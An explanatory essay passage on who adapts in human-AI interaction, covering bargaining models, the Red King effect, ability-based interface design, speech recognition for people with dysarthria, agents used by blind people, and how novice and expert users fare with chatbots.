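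Bargaining outcomes depend on impatience as well as reputation. When obstinate people become very rare and come in enough varieties, delay disappears and each side's share depends on the two discount rates. A person twice as impatient as the other side gets one third. An AI system can be the more patient side, so a user with a deadline may give in to a system that holds out, just as systems give in to people.

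Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in a laboratory by adding obstinate bargainers to the game. Participants imitated these bargainers, broadly as the theory predicts, though some instead opened with accommodating demands.

Robot and chatbot users don't do these calculations and seldom know how common rigid people are, but they only have to notice that refusing worked to have an incentive to do it again. Getting current language models to yield may also take little effort. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), models negotiating with each other correctly inferred what the other side valued but often failed to use that information, and opening offers largely determined the final deals. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that some models hold to their opening position, while others stay warm and accommodating as they drift towards the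 other side's number. A person facing an accommodating model has good reason to open with an extreme demand and repeat it.

### How fast learners can end up with less

Rigidity can be an advantage even when nobody is faking it. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that when two species help each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Thomas Schelling's version of the game of chicken illustrates why. Two drivers race towards each other, and one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then has to turn to avoid a crash, because the first no longer can.

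In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner applied the idea to groups of people. Members of a small group often meet members of a large one, who mostly meet each other. The small group therefore learns to deal with the large one faster than vice versa, and in many cases ends up with less, even if nobody is prejudiced and the groups are otherwise identical.

To see why, take a game from O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*. Two people divide 10 points by each making a low, equal or high demand. They get what they ask for if the demands fit within 10, and nothing otherwise. Before any convention exists, the other person is about equally likely to make each of the three demands, and the average earnings are:

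| Low and high demands | Earned by asking low | Earned by asking for 5 | Earned by asking high | Who tends to gain in O'Connor's simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | The slower group |
| 3 and 7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 | The slower group |
| 2 and 8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | The faster group, slightly |
| 1 and 9 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | The faster group, slightly |

When the low demand is 4, asking for 4 is the best choice for everyone at first, and the fast learners discover this first. The slow learners then meet more and more people who ask for 4, and learn that asking for 6 works. Once both sides settle, the fast learners can't do better than 4. When the low demand is only 1 or 2, asking high beats asking low from the start, so the fast learners become demanding and the slow learners accommodate them. This reversal is weaker because both sides usually end up asking for 5.

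O'Connor's other simulations show how easily the result changes. With nine possible demands instead of three, the faster group had a small advantage. When the simulated people were risk-averse, preferring a small certain gain to the chance of a large one, the advantage went back to the slower group. The slower group also had the advantage, even with demands of 2 and 8, when people tended to start by asking strangers from the other group for the high share, or when they brought in an existing custom that favoured the majority. In these last two cases, the fast learners adapted to unfair treatment before it could change.

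Which side benefits also depends on the timescale. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) added rare random mutations to a similar model, so that two species could eventually leave an arrangement they had settled into. Several of the short-run results then disappeared or reversed. For example, a species that evolves faster because its generations are shorter can lose out at first but is at no disadvantage in the long run. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) found that adding rewards, or giving one side more partners, could also turn one effect into the other.

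Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, looked for the effect in people. They ran 14 sessions, each with six people in the majority and two in the minority, and everyone played only against members of the other group. Participants could ask for 4 or 6, but not 5, and didn't know there were groups. Minority members played in all 100 rounds, and majority members played in about a third of them.

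In the first 20 rounds, the groups made the low demand about equally often. In the last 20, the minority made it 69% of the time and the majority 50% (p = 0.04). With these payoffs, this gap meant that the majority player earned an average of 0.38 points more per game than the minority player. Results varied widely between sessions. In one, the minority always asked for 4 and the majority nearly always asked for 6, while in another the minority did clearly better. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive, partly because an experiment this size had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found. The game also left out the equal split, which made the effect more likely to appear than in many real situations.

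No experiment here tested the effect between people and AI systems, so the following examples are extrapolations from the model. A robot that adjusts within minutes learns faster than a person with fixed habits, so it may settle into doing things the person's way. A chatbot that developers update every few months learns more slowly than someone who uses it every day, so that person will probably find some phrasing that works and stick with it, even if a small change to the chatbot would have saved them the trouble. In both cases, the faster learner does the adapting, even if the other side could adapt with less effort.

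### Committing to a rule in advance

The most direct way to remove the reward for refusing to adapt is to decide who adapts by a rule that ignores refusals. A robot could alternate between its own way and the person's, or always follow the person in some jobs and always lead in others. If people know the rule and believe the robot will follow it, they gain nothing by acting rigid.

A commitment never to yield has to be credible, and it gives power to whoever makes it. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* extends the bargaining model by letting negotiators threaten to walk out. If one of them can set a deadline, the two reach an efficient deal, but the one who sets it gains bargaining power. A company that programs thousands of robots never to yield has similar power over each of its users. The company may save everyone time, but it also decides how its users will do the job.

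Participants had less trust in the robot that never yielded than in the one that sometimes did. But Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that constant generosity doesn't win people's cooperation either. In their experiment, 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner and then chose whether to cooperate or take advantage. People cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than with other people. When the agents had instructions to balance their own interest against the shared one, people cooperated with them as much as with other people.

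The fair agents usually cooperated but sometimes broke their promises, which makes them a poor model for an assistant. People also met a new partner each round, so they weren't responding to one agent's reputation. Still, the result suggests that a system can stand up for a shared interest without losing people's goodwill.

A rule that ignores refusals is the worst option for someone who can't change. If the robot always insists, the table never leaves the room. If the robot alternates, that person fails on every other trip and averages 7.5 points instead of 15. The rule therefore needs an exception for people who can't comply, but other people can then pretend that they can't comply either.

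### Making rigidity costly to fake

Designers could instead have the AI yield only to people who have put up with a delay or some other burden for holding out. This can work because people who can't change stand to lose the whole job, so they have more reason to accept the burden than people who just prefer not to change, since those people gain only the difference between the two ways.

Suppose someone values doing the job their own way at 12 and the robot's way at 10, and each refusal delays the job and cuts its value by 10%. If the robot yields after one refusal, holding out is worth 10.8, so the person gains by pretending to be rigid. If the robot yields only after two refusals, holding out is worth 9.7, so the person will switch to the robot's way.

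The person who can't switch has to go through both refusals every time, and gets 9.7 instead of 12. If others preferred their own way more strongly, valuing it at 15, the robot would need to wait for four refusals to deter them, and the person who can't switch would lose about a third of the job's value. So the more others are tempted to pretend they can't switch, the more this rule hurts people who really can't. Asking for proof once and remembering the answer would let one check cover many jobs, but the person would have to disclose something about themselves and convince somebody that it is true.

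A better test is to offer something useful only to people with a real difficulty, such as buttons for someone who can't hold a joystick to the right. Someone who merely wants the left-hand bottle gains nothing by claiming to have trouble with the joystick. This works only when the person has another way to do what the robot wants, and someone who can't lift one end of a table may not have one.

### Accepting some pretence

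The last option is to yield to everyone who refuses, accepting that some are only pretending they can't switch. The argument for it is that wrongly insisting does more harm than wrongly yielding. In the table game, yielding to someone who could have switched loses 5 points, because the team gets 15 instead of 20. Insisting with someone who can't switch loses all 15. If the robot had to choose once and for all, it should yield whenever more than a quarter of the people who refuse are truly unable to switch.

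How much pretence that allows depends on how common inability is. Say that 10% of people can't switch and that a share m of the others pretend they can't. The proportion of refusals that are genuine is then

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9m}$$

This stays above a quarter until m reaches one third. If only 1% of people were unable to switch, it would fall below a quarter once 3% of the others pretended. The smaller the group that needs the robot to yield, the fewer pretenders it takes to make yielding look like bad policy, at least to a designer who counts only points.

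For people who can't change, this is the best option while it lasts, because they get what they need without delay or proof. The burden falls on others. When one person works with one robot, pretence may do little harm, and "pretence" may be too strong a word for someone who prefers their own way and says no. In a team, a worker who acts rigid can leave the adjusting to a colleague who is honest about being flexible. If that colleague starts refusing too, m rises, and the designers have more reason to withdraw the option from everyone.

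## Disability and access when a partner cannot adapt

When a person and a robot carry a table through a door, they can turn it only two ways, so if the person can't turn it the robot's way, the robot has to turn it the person's way. Software can be adapted in many more ways. If someone can't hit a small button, designers can make it bigger without having to work out whether the person was unwilling or unable. *Ability-based design* extends this to whole systems. It holds that a system should fit what a person can do, so that the person doesn't have to buy, learn or improvise a way to fit the system.

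### Changing the system instead of the person

Every design assumes that its users have certain abilities. *Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a university information kiosk with the instruction "just touch the screen". To do that, a visitor has to read the instruction, raise an arm, extend one finger, land it accurately, hold it steady and lift it without sliding. Designing for the average person doesn't help much, because there may be no such person. After the Second World War, the US Air Force measured 4,063 pilots to build a cockpit for the average one. Gilbert Daniels, a scientist, checked ten of the most important measurements and found that no pilot was close to the average on all ten.

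The older approach is to give the person an extra device. An earlier article with the same title, by Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues (2011), describes someone who types with a stick held in the mouth. The typist has worked out how to operate a keyboard that works the same way for every user, and must also find, pay for and maintain the stick. Such burdens discourage people from using these devices, and the article cites research in which no more than 60% of people who said they needed access technology used it.

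The 2018 version of ability-based design has seven principles:

| Principle | What designers do | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Start from what the person can do | Yes |
| Accountability | Respond to poor results by changing the system, leaving users as they are | Yes |
| Availability | Use parts and software that people can afford and obtain | Yes |
| Adaptability | Let the interface adjust itself, or let people adjust it | Optional |
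| Transparency | Let people see, preview, override and undo adjustments | Optional |
| Performance | Measure or predict how well the person does | Optional |
| Context | Detect conditions such as walking, cold or glare | Optional |

Under the principle of accountability, designers should change the system to suit the person, regardless of the person's estimated adaptability, α. A planner that weighs α against rewards would instead leave more of the adapting to a person who seemed flexible.

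A program called SUPPLE, for example, first gives the user a short test of pointing, clicking, dragging and choosing from lists. It uses the results to build a statistical model of how long that person takes to make different movements. It then searches possible sizes, positions and groupings of the controls for the layout that the model predicts will be fastest.

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, one layout has small buttons 100 pixels apart, and the other has large buttons 500 pixels apart. Ana moves slowly but accurately, taking 1 second per 100 pixels. Ben takes 0.1 seconds per 100 pixels but needs 3 extra seconds to land on a small button.

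| | Small buttons, close together | Large buttons, far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| **Ben** | 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

SUPPLE would give Ana the first layout and Ben the second. It made similar choices for real users, giving people with muscular dystrophy small, tightly packed controls and people with cerebral palsy large, widely spaced ones. It based these choices only on the test results, with no information about either condition.

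In a 2008 study of people with motor impairments, these custom layouts were 26% faster to use and 73% more accurate than the manufacturers' defaults. They closed more than 60% of the performance gap between people with and without motor impairments. The benefit varied in an earlier pilot by Gajos, Wobbrock and Weld, reported in *Automatically generating user interfaces* (2007). One person completed tasks that she couldn't do at all with the standard interface, while the others ranged from 43% faster to 3% slower. SUPPLE also let users override its choices, because a model built from measurements of a person can be wrong about them.

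Some adaptations help people with disabilities without disadvantaging anyone else. The Angle Mouse slows the cursor when its path zigzags, which makes targets easier to hit. People with motor impairments were about 18% more accurate with it than with the standard Windows mouse, and it made no significant difference to other people. Nobody without an impairment therefore has a reason to fake one to get this help.

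### How often speech recognition fails

Speech is harder to accommodate than pointing, because the system has to work out what the person is saying. Researchers usually measure its mistakes with the *word error rate*. They take a correct transcript of N words, count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

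Modern speech recognition systems have a word error rate below 5% on typical speech. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speaking. The leading services had error rates of 1% to 2% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service had an error rate above 51% for the four with severe dysarthria.

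At that rate, voice control is close to useless. If each word independently has a 49% chance of being right, a four-word command comes out right only 6% of the time.

Four of the services were language models that accept audio, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did no better on severe dysarthria than ordinary speech recognition, although they might be expected to guess unclear words from context. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its error rate from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages. The exact figures matter less than the gap between mild and severe cases, because there were only eight speakers and better models have since appeared.

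Researchers have to decide what counts as a correct transcript before they can measure how well a system transcribes people who stammer. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) gives the example of a recording that one system transcribes as "and I got it" and another as "and i got i i got it". If the correct transcript is what the speaker meant to say, the first system has made no errors and the second has inserted three words into a four-word sentence, for an error rate of 75%. If it is every sound the speaker made, the second system has made no errors and the first has deleted three of seven words, for an error rate of 43%.

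When a person stammers, most researchers treat the words the speaker intended as the correct transcript, usually without saying so. That suits someone dictating an email but not a speech therapist who needs a record of the repetitions. Earlier studies found that speech recognition systems fail more often as a stammer becomes more severe.

Dialect also affects how accurately systems recognize speech. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues found that systems from five large companies had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are old, but *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes the gaps between standard and minority varieties of English as enduring.

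### What people do to be understood

Many people respond by changing how they speak. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) collected accounts from users in several parts of the United States. A participant in Tucson said they thought "a lot more about how I'm talking" than in daily life. Another, in Miami Beach, used a "non-Miami accent" for voice calls and described it as how "normal people talk". A third, on the Gulf Coast, said Siri called the wrong person when asked for friends whose names have Black cultural roots.

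People who change how they speak so that software understands them are flexible partners, and their effort makes the software look better than it is. If someone puts on a different accent and the command works, the company records a success.

Many people with dysarthria can't make that adjustment. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes the experience of Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy whose speech most strangers can't understand. When he has something long to say, he types it and has a synthetic voice read it out. But he types slowly, few people wait, and he would rather use his own voice, so in ordinary conversation he just talks. Most listeners soon give up.

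People who know Condado well understand his speech almost perfectly. When he was Lobo's student more than 25 years ago, a classmate had to repeat his questions for Lobo, who gradually learned to understand him without help. Condado's speech therefore has regular patterns, and the two reasoned that a machine could learn them too.

### Teaching the software to understand one person

They started with Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI has released for anyone to use, and trained it further on a few hundred recordings of Condado. They used *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of extra values alongside it. This takes much less computing power than retraining the whole model and makes it less likely that the model simply memorizes the recordings. On 100 utterances left out of the training data, the error rate of the larger of their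 two models fell from 30% to 12%. Condado then built a phone app that recognizes his speech and repeats it in a synthetic voice.

Condado and Lobo say other people could build such a system with a few hours of labelled recordings and a couple of days of computing. That is much less work than typing out every conversation for years, but it still puts the burden of adapting on the disabled person. Condado is also a computer scientist with a long-time collaborator, advantages that others may not have. Condado and Lobo see building the system as a source of independence, which it may well be for people who want to build one.

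Pooling recordings spreads the work of recording among many people. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams received over 400 hours of speech from more than 500 people with various speech disabilities. The best entry had an error rate of 8.11%. If models trained on pooled recordings work for people who didn't contribute to them, a new user may not need to record anything. However, an average error rate can hide people for whom the system still fails.

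| Speakers | System | Word error rate | Chance of getting a four-word command right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | Modern systems | Under 5% | Over 81% |
| Mild dysarthria | Leading commercial services | 1–2% | 92–96% |
| Severe dysarthria | All eight commercial services | Over 51% | Under 6% |
| Condado | Whisper as released | 30% | 24% |
| Condado | Whisper trained on his voice | 12% | 60% |
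| Various speech disabilities | Best entry in the 2025 challenge | 8% | 71% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats errors as independent. The recordings also differ between studies, so only the two Condado rows are directly comparable.

### AI agents that blind people cannot check

A blind person may be able to operate every control of an AI agent and still have no way to tell whether it is right. In the position paper *Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents often fail blind and low-vision people for this reason. They define *accessibility alignment* as the fit between an agent's goals, behaviour and tests on one side and the abilities and circumstances of these users on the other. They describe four common failures:

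- **Silent failures.** The agent acts on wrong information and gives no sign of doubt.
- **Overconfident hallucinations.** The agent fills a gap, such as the blurred part of a prescription label, with something plausible.
- **Miscalibrated autonomy.** The agent books a ride to an unverified place without asking, or asks needless questions when little is at stake.
- **Cognitive overload.** The agent talks too much or at the wrong moment, for example while the person is listening for traffic.

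These failures come partly from how the agent plans and checks its work. Designers tend to assume that users can check an answer by looking at it, recover from a mistake by trying again, and see the same scene as the agent.

An accessible interface can't fix every access problem, because the agent may also need to make different decisions for different users. Suppose an agent reads a dose from a photo of a medicine label, and taking another photo requires 1 unit of effort from the user. A sighted user who hears a wrong dose can correct it by glancing at the label, which also takes 1 unit. The agent should always give that user its best guess, because even a poor guess is sometimes right. If a blind user would take the wrong dose and suffer 100 units of harm, the agent should ask for another photo unless it is more than 99% sure. Guessing at 95% would be a bad decision for this user, even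 if the interface worked well with a screen reader.

Better models will solve part of the problem, since an agent that can read nearly every label with 99.9% confidence will rarely need a second photo. But it still has to recognise the exceptions, and Hu and colleagues point out that greater confidence can make things worse for people who can't detect errors. They also note that many existing tools can't act on such concerns. For instance, a route planner may have no setting for avoiding unlit crossings, and an image-recognition tool may be unable to decline to answer.

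The paper's argument is stronger than its measurements. Hu and colleagues reviewed 778 assistance tasks from 417 publications, but they did not measure how often current agents fail at them. The tasks also reflect what researchers have chosen to study, which may differ from what blind people most need.

Interfaces still fail in simpler ways. Puri and Dixon (2026), in *Designing AI for Real Users*, cite a persistent fault in Microsoft's Copilot that made screen readers announce only part of a reply. They also describe shop chatbots with unlabelled buttons and new messages that screen readers don't announce. If the chatbot is the only way to get a refund, a blind customer may lose the money.

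The way companies work is part of the explanation. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who develop AI products at a large software company. Some had worked on features that nobody tested with disabled people, and they lacked data about disabled users. The standard web accessibility guidelines were little help in making a model's answers accessible, because they don't cover generated content.

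### When one way of communicating counts as normal

Autistic people often meet systems whose designers treat non-autistic communication as the goal. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed studies of robots for autistic people and found that most were about providing treatment. The more human-like robots tended to act as mentors, either diagnosing people or helping them behave in ways the researchers considered more human. Robots that recorded eye contact did so mostly for therapy, skills training or diagnosis.

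The robots in these studies are meant to get autistic people to adapt. Most of the researchers didn't involve autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth didn't include their views at any stage. Only 13.9% of the studies used robots that don't look human, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer them. The review doesn't measure how the robots affected the people who used them.

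Pressure to sound normal can also come from software that people never chose to use. Rizvi, who is neurodivergent, describes using simpler language to sound more "human" because AI-detection tools might otherwise label her writing as machine-generated. This is only one person's account, but she is making the same kind of adjustment as someone who puts on a different accent for a voice assistant.

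### Detecting a need or letting people choose

SUPPLE openly asks people to take a test, but software can also assess them in the background. Wobbrock and colleagues describe programs that analysed ordinary mouse movements and could identify people with pointing problems or Parkinson's disease with over 90% accuracy. Such detection could spare people the trouble of finding the right settings, but it could also reveal an illness they haven't told anyone about or don't know they have.

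It would often be wrong, too. Suppose 1% of users have Parkinson's and the software is right 90% of the time, both for them and for everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly flag 9 of the 10 who have the disease and wrongly flag 99 of the other 990. Only about 8% of the people it flagged would have Parkinson's. A wrong flag is trivial if the software only offers bigger buttons, but it could be serious if an employer or insurer sees it.

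This is a good reason to measure only what the adaptation needs. SUPPLE needs data on how someone moves the mouse but doesn't need a diagnosis. But a stored record of those movements could reveal an illness to someone else, so where the data goes also matters. Condado's system keeps his recordings on his own devices.

Elavsky, Vindedal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards softerware* that automatic adaptation also raises questions of trust, awareness and control, and they prefer settings that people choose for themselves. When low-vision users adjusted their charts, all chose larger text, but their other choices varied and included greyscale on white and dark mode. An automatic system that put them all in one "low vision" category would have got many of their settings wrong.

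Choosing adjustments takes effort. Elavsky and colleagues listed 195 kinds of adjustment with 774 options, but cut these to 33 kinds and 137 options for blind and low-vision users because the full list would have been too much to deal with. They argue that fixing a problem should take less effort than the problem itself. If setting up a ticket machine takes 5 minutes and saves 5 seconds per ticket, someone who buys two tickets a year would need 30 years to save the time spent on setup.

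One solution is to carry a person's settings from one device to the next. The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure, which Wobbrock and colleagues describe, stores the person's needs and preferences online or on a portable token and uses them to set up each device. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a profile of someone's needs can disclose a disability, just as a record of their mouse use can. A token the person carries seems safer than a central database, provided the devices don't keep copies.

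People also need fine control over what they share. In *Reflections and Recommendations on AI Adoption Practice from a Mixed-Ability Research Group* (Madan, Surabiyil Bindu and colleagues, 2026), five members of a research team discuss how they use AI. A blind professor on the team would find it valuable to connect Google's Gemini to work files, but says the access controls are all or nothing, and the files include data about students and research participants. The professor can either expose other people's information or keep spending extra time on inaccessible software.

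For many adaptations, the best approach is probably for the system to detect what might help and let the person decide whether to use it. One program that Wobbrock and colleagues describe monitors how someone types and recommends keyboard settings, such as how long to hold a key before it repeats. The person doesn't have to know that the setting exists, and nothing changes without their agreement. If the analysis stays on the device, the company need not learn anything about them. Suggestions won't work for someone who can't read or respond to them, so the defaults have to be usable from the start.

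### What European law requires

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, sets binding accessibility requirements for many digital products and services, including online shops. Puri and Dixon explain that these requirements were written for digital services in general, not specifically for AI. A shop's chatbot has to be accessible because it is part of the shop's service.

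The EU AI Act takes effect in stages and focuses on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must meet EU accessibility requirements, but most shopping assistants are not classed as high-risk. Neither law sets an error rate that voice assistants must meet for people with dysarthria. Companies also have little guidance on making a model's answers accessible, so a chatbot could pass a check of its buttons and labels and still read out the wrong dose.

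## Inexperienced users of AI assistants

Someone new to chatbots may keep the first answer because they don't know a second request could improve it. They look like a rigid partner (α near zero), but many would probably adapt if they knew it would help, as people did when the robot asked aloud for the table to go the other way. They also look just like satisfied users, because both stop typing.

### Failures that nobody mentions

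An *invisible failure* is a conversation that seems to end well but doesn't give the user what they needed. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for such failures in about 27,000 English conversations from a service that gave people free, anonymous access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their transcripts. They used language models to label each conversation for the user's skill with AI, the difficulty of the task, and whether anything had gone wrong. The main results cover 20,969 conversations because the researchers set aside two large batches of unusual ones, such as messages that seem to come from an automated account in a gaming group.

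| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| **Average task difficulty, from 1 to 5** | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| **Conversations in which the user refined the work with the AI** | Under 1% | 93% |
| **Conversations with a failure** | 24% | 64% |
| **Share of failures that were invisible** | 86% | 22% |
| **Share of failures that were visible** | 12% | 59% |

(The remaining failures were mixed, with one part that showed and another that didn't.)

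Skilled users push back more, which helps to explain both their higher failure rate and the lower share of their failures that are invisible. If two people each get a contract summary that omits the notice period, and one of them points this out, the models record a visible failure. If the other says thanks and leaves, the models record an invisible failure if they detect the omission and a success if they don't. Skilled users also set harder tasks and have longer conversations, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

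The shares of 86% and 22% make the difference in unnoticed problems look larger than it is. Per 100 conversations, the least skilled users have about 21 invisible failures and the most skilled about 14. The most skilled also have 12 or so mixed failures, so part of a problem goes unmentioned at least as often in their conversations. The two groups differ much more in the problems they catch. The most skilled have about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations, compared with 3 for the least skilled.

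Potts and Sudhof also fitted a statistical model that controlled for difficulty, conversation length and subject. Each step up their four-level skill scale doubled the odds that a failure was visible, but raised the odds of a conversation with no failure by only about 12%. The 12% figure is hard to interpret because the model compares people who sent the same number of messages, and sending more messages is a large part of what skilled users did differently.

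The ratings also overlap. A user who corrects the chatbot gets a higher skill rating and makes the failure visible, so part of the link between skill and visible failure comes from how the conversations were rated. The models rated conversations rather than people, so an expert who asks only one quick question may count as unskilled. All the data come from one free service, and the newest model on it was GPT-4.1 mini, in July 2025. Current models are much more capable, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

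Inexperienced users' silence about failures may persist. The least skilled users were most associated with what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user leaves without reaching their goal or complaining. A company that learns from complaints will miss these failures.

### Skill with AI and skill in the task

To correct a chatbot, a user has to know that corrections work and know enough about the subject to spot the mistake. Potts and Sudhof rated how people used the AI but didn't measure what those people knew about the task.

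*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) studied 36 students in a graduate data-science course in spring 2025. The students came from fields as different as computer science, journalism and music, and they rated their technical experience separately from their experience with AI and with communication. In 15-minute exercises without AI, the technically experienced students did significantly better. With AI, the gap was no longer significant. In four longer homework assignments, where everyone could use Google's Gemini, technical experience predicted higher grades, while experience with AI and with communication did not. Gemini didn't close the gap on the homework, but the study can't show whether it narrowed the gap, because nobody did the homework without AI.

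Novices and experienced students both used AI in roughly 36% of steps, but novices used it more reactively. When novices asked for a plan or an improvement, they were already stuck 64% of the time, compared with 43% for experienced students.

Knowledge of the task helped with one recurring error. Gemini didn't have the column names in the students' data, so it kept writing code for columns that didn't exist. An experienced student fixed the problem by finding the true name, "#current_players", and putting it in the request. A novice, who didn't realise what information Gemini was missing, told it not to use columns that didn't exist, pasted in the error message, tried several rewordings and gave up.

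A much larger set of records from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated how well each user understood the task, so an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules the script must enforce counts as an expert.

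Novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Working in software made much less difference. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded by the same measure 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. The ratings of expertise and success also overlap, since a user who corrected Claude looked more expert, and a user's explicit approval counted as evidence of success.

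Experience with the chatbot has a smaller association with success. In a March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude rated the earlier group's conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as country and choice of model. With 36 students, Ma and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small.

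Experienced users may succeed more often because they learned with practice, but the same difference could appear if nobody learned. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group quit, the average among those who remain rises to about 73%. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see the people who left, and that early adopters may have been different from the start.

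Even experienced users check less when an answer looks finished. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with several messages each. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, people were 15 percentage points more likely to explain their goal, but 5 points less likely to point out missing context and 4 points less likely to check facts. They may have tested the result outside the conversation. The sample also excludes people who left after a single answer, as many novices do.

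### When AI narrows the gap

An experiment can show who gains most from having AI because, unlike usage records, it can include people who work without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to diagnose the problem from an attached report and propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

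Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less education. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller. Both groups improved, the less educated by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83.

The task required little skill with AI because the researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant and gave participants a short tutorial. More and less educated participants both sent almost three messages on average, but the more educated were 7.5 percentage points more likely to work through the problem in organised stages and 10 points less likely to paste in the assistant's text unchanged.

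Pasting seems to have done little harm to scores on the task. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent little time scored as well as those who spent longer. All participants then answered questions about the problem without AI, and those who had spent longer scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher. People chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. On average, having had the assistant did not make participants worse at these questions.

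Cruces and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which found that AI helps weaker workers more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Novices and less skilled agents resolved about 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced agents' rate barely changed. Noy and Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved quality and saved time, and people who had started out weaker gained more.

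Some studies found that AI assistants helped stronger or more experienced users more. When Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, profits and revenues didn't change on average, because the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost. Among software developers, three experiments with 4,867 participants found larger gains for the less experienced, but data on more than 160,000 developers showed gains concentrated among the experienced.

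### Who has to judge the answer

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) proposes that the direction of the effect depends on the *judgement burden*, the expertise and effort someone needs to tell good AI output from bad. The customer-support assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations, so a novice could follow its suggestions safely. The Kenyan entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they acted on.

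A calculation with made-up numbers shows how an assistant can narrow or widen the performance gap between the same two people. Alone, a novice gets 40% of problems right and an expert 80%. With an assistant, the novice accepts every answer, while the expert catches and fixes four out of five mistakes.

| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No assistant** | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| **Assistant right 95% of the time** | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
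| **Assistant right 60% of the time** | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| **Assistant right 30% of the time** | 30% | 86% | 56 points |

In this example, the gap widens only if the assistant is wrong more than half the time. The novice would then do better to ignore it on most problems, but can't tell which ones. Better models should therefore narrow many gaps, unless people move on to tasks that are as hard for the new model as the old tasks were for the old one.

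Dang and Nguyen studied what happens when someone other than the student judges the AI's output. For half of a first-year economics course, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a named tutor had checked. The researchers compared marks on the two halves of the exam in that year and the year before, with 85 students in each year. The checked materials were associated with an advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50, about three-quarters of which came from the weakest fifth of students. The share of marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison. Checking everything took the tutor about two and a half hours over five weeks.

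The result fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because no students got the same materials unchecked. Extra podcasts and quizzes of any quality might have helped the weakest students most. Marks rose by only 0.73 in the half with the new materials, and the rest of the advantage comes from a fall of 1.61 in the other half. Students may have moved revision time from that half to the one with the new materials. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge these problems and call for a comparison of checked and unchecked versions of the same material.

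The explanation was easy to fit to the results for support agents and entrepreneurs because those results were already known, but it doesn't obviously account for the opposite findings about developers, who were doing the same kind of work. Nor does it obviously explain why the gap in the data-science course depended on whether students had 15 minutes or two weeks, though the longer assignments may also have called for more judgement.

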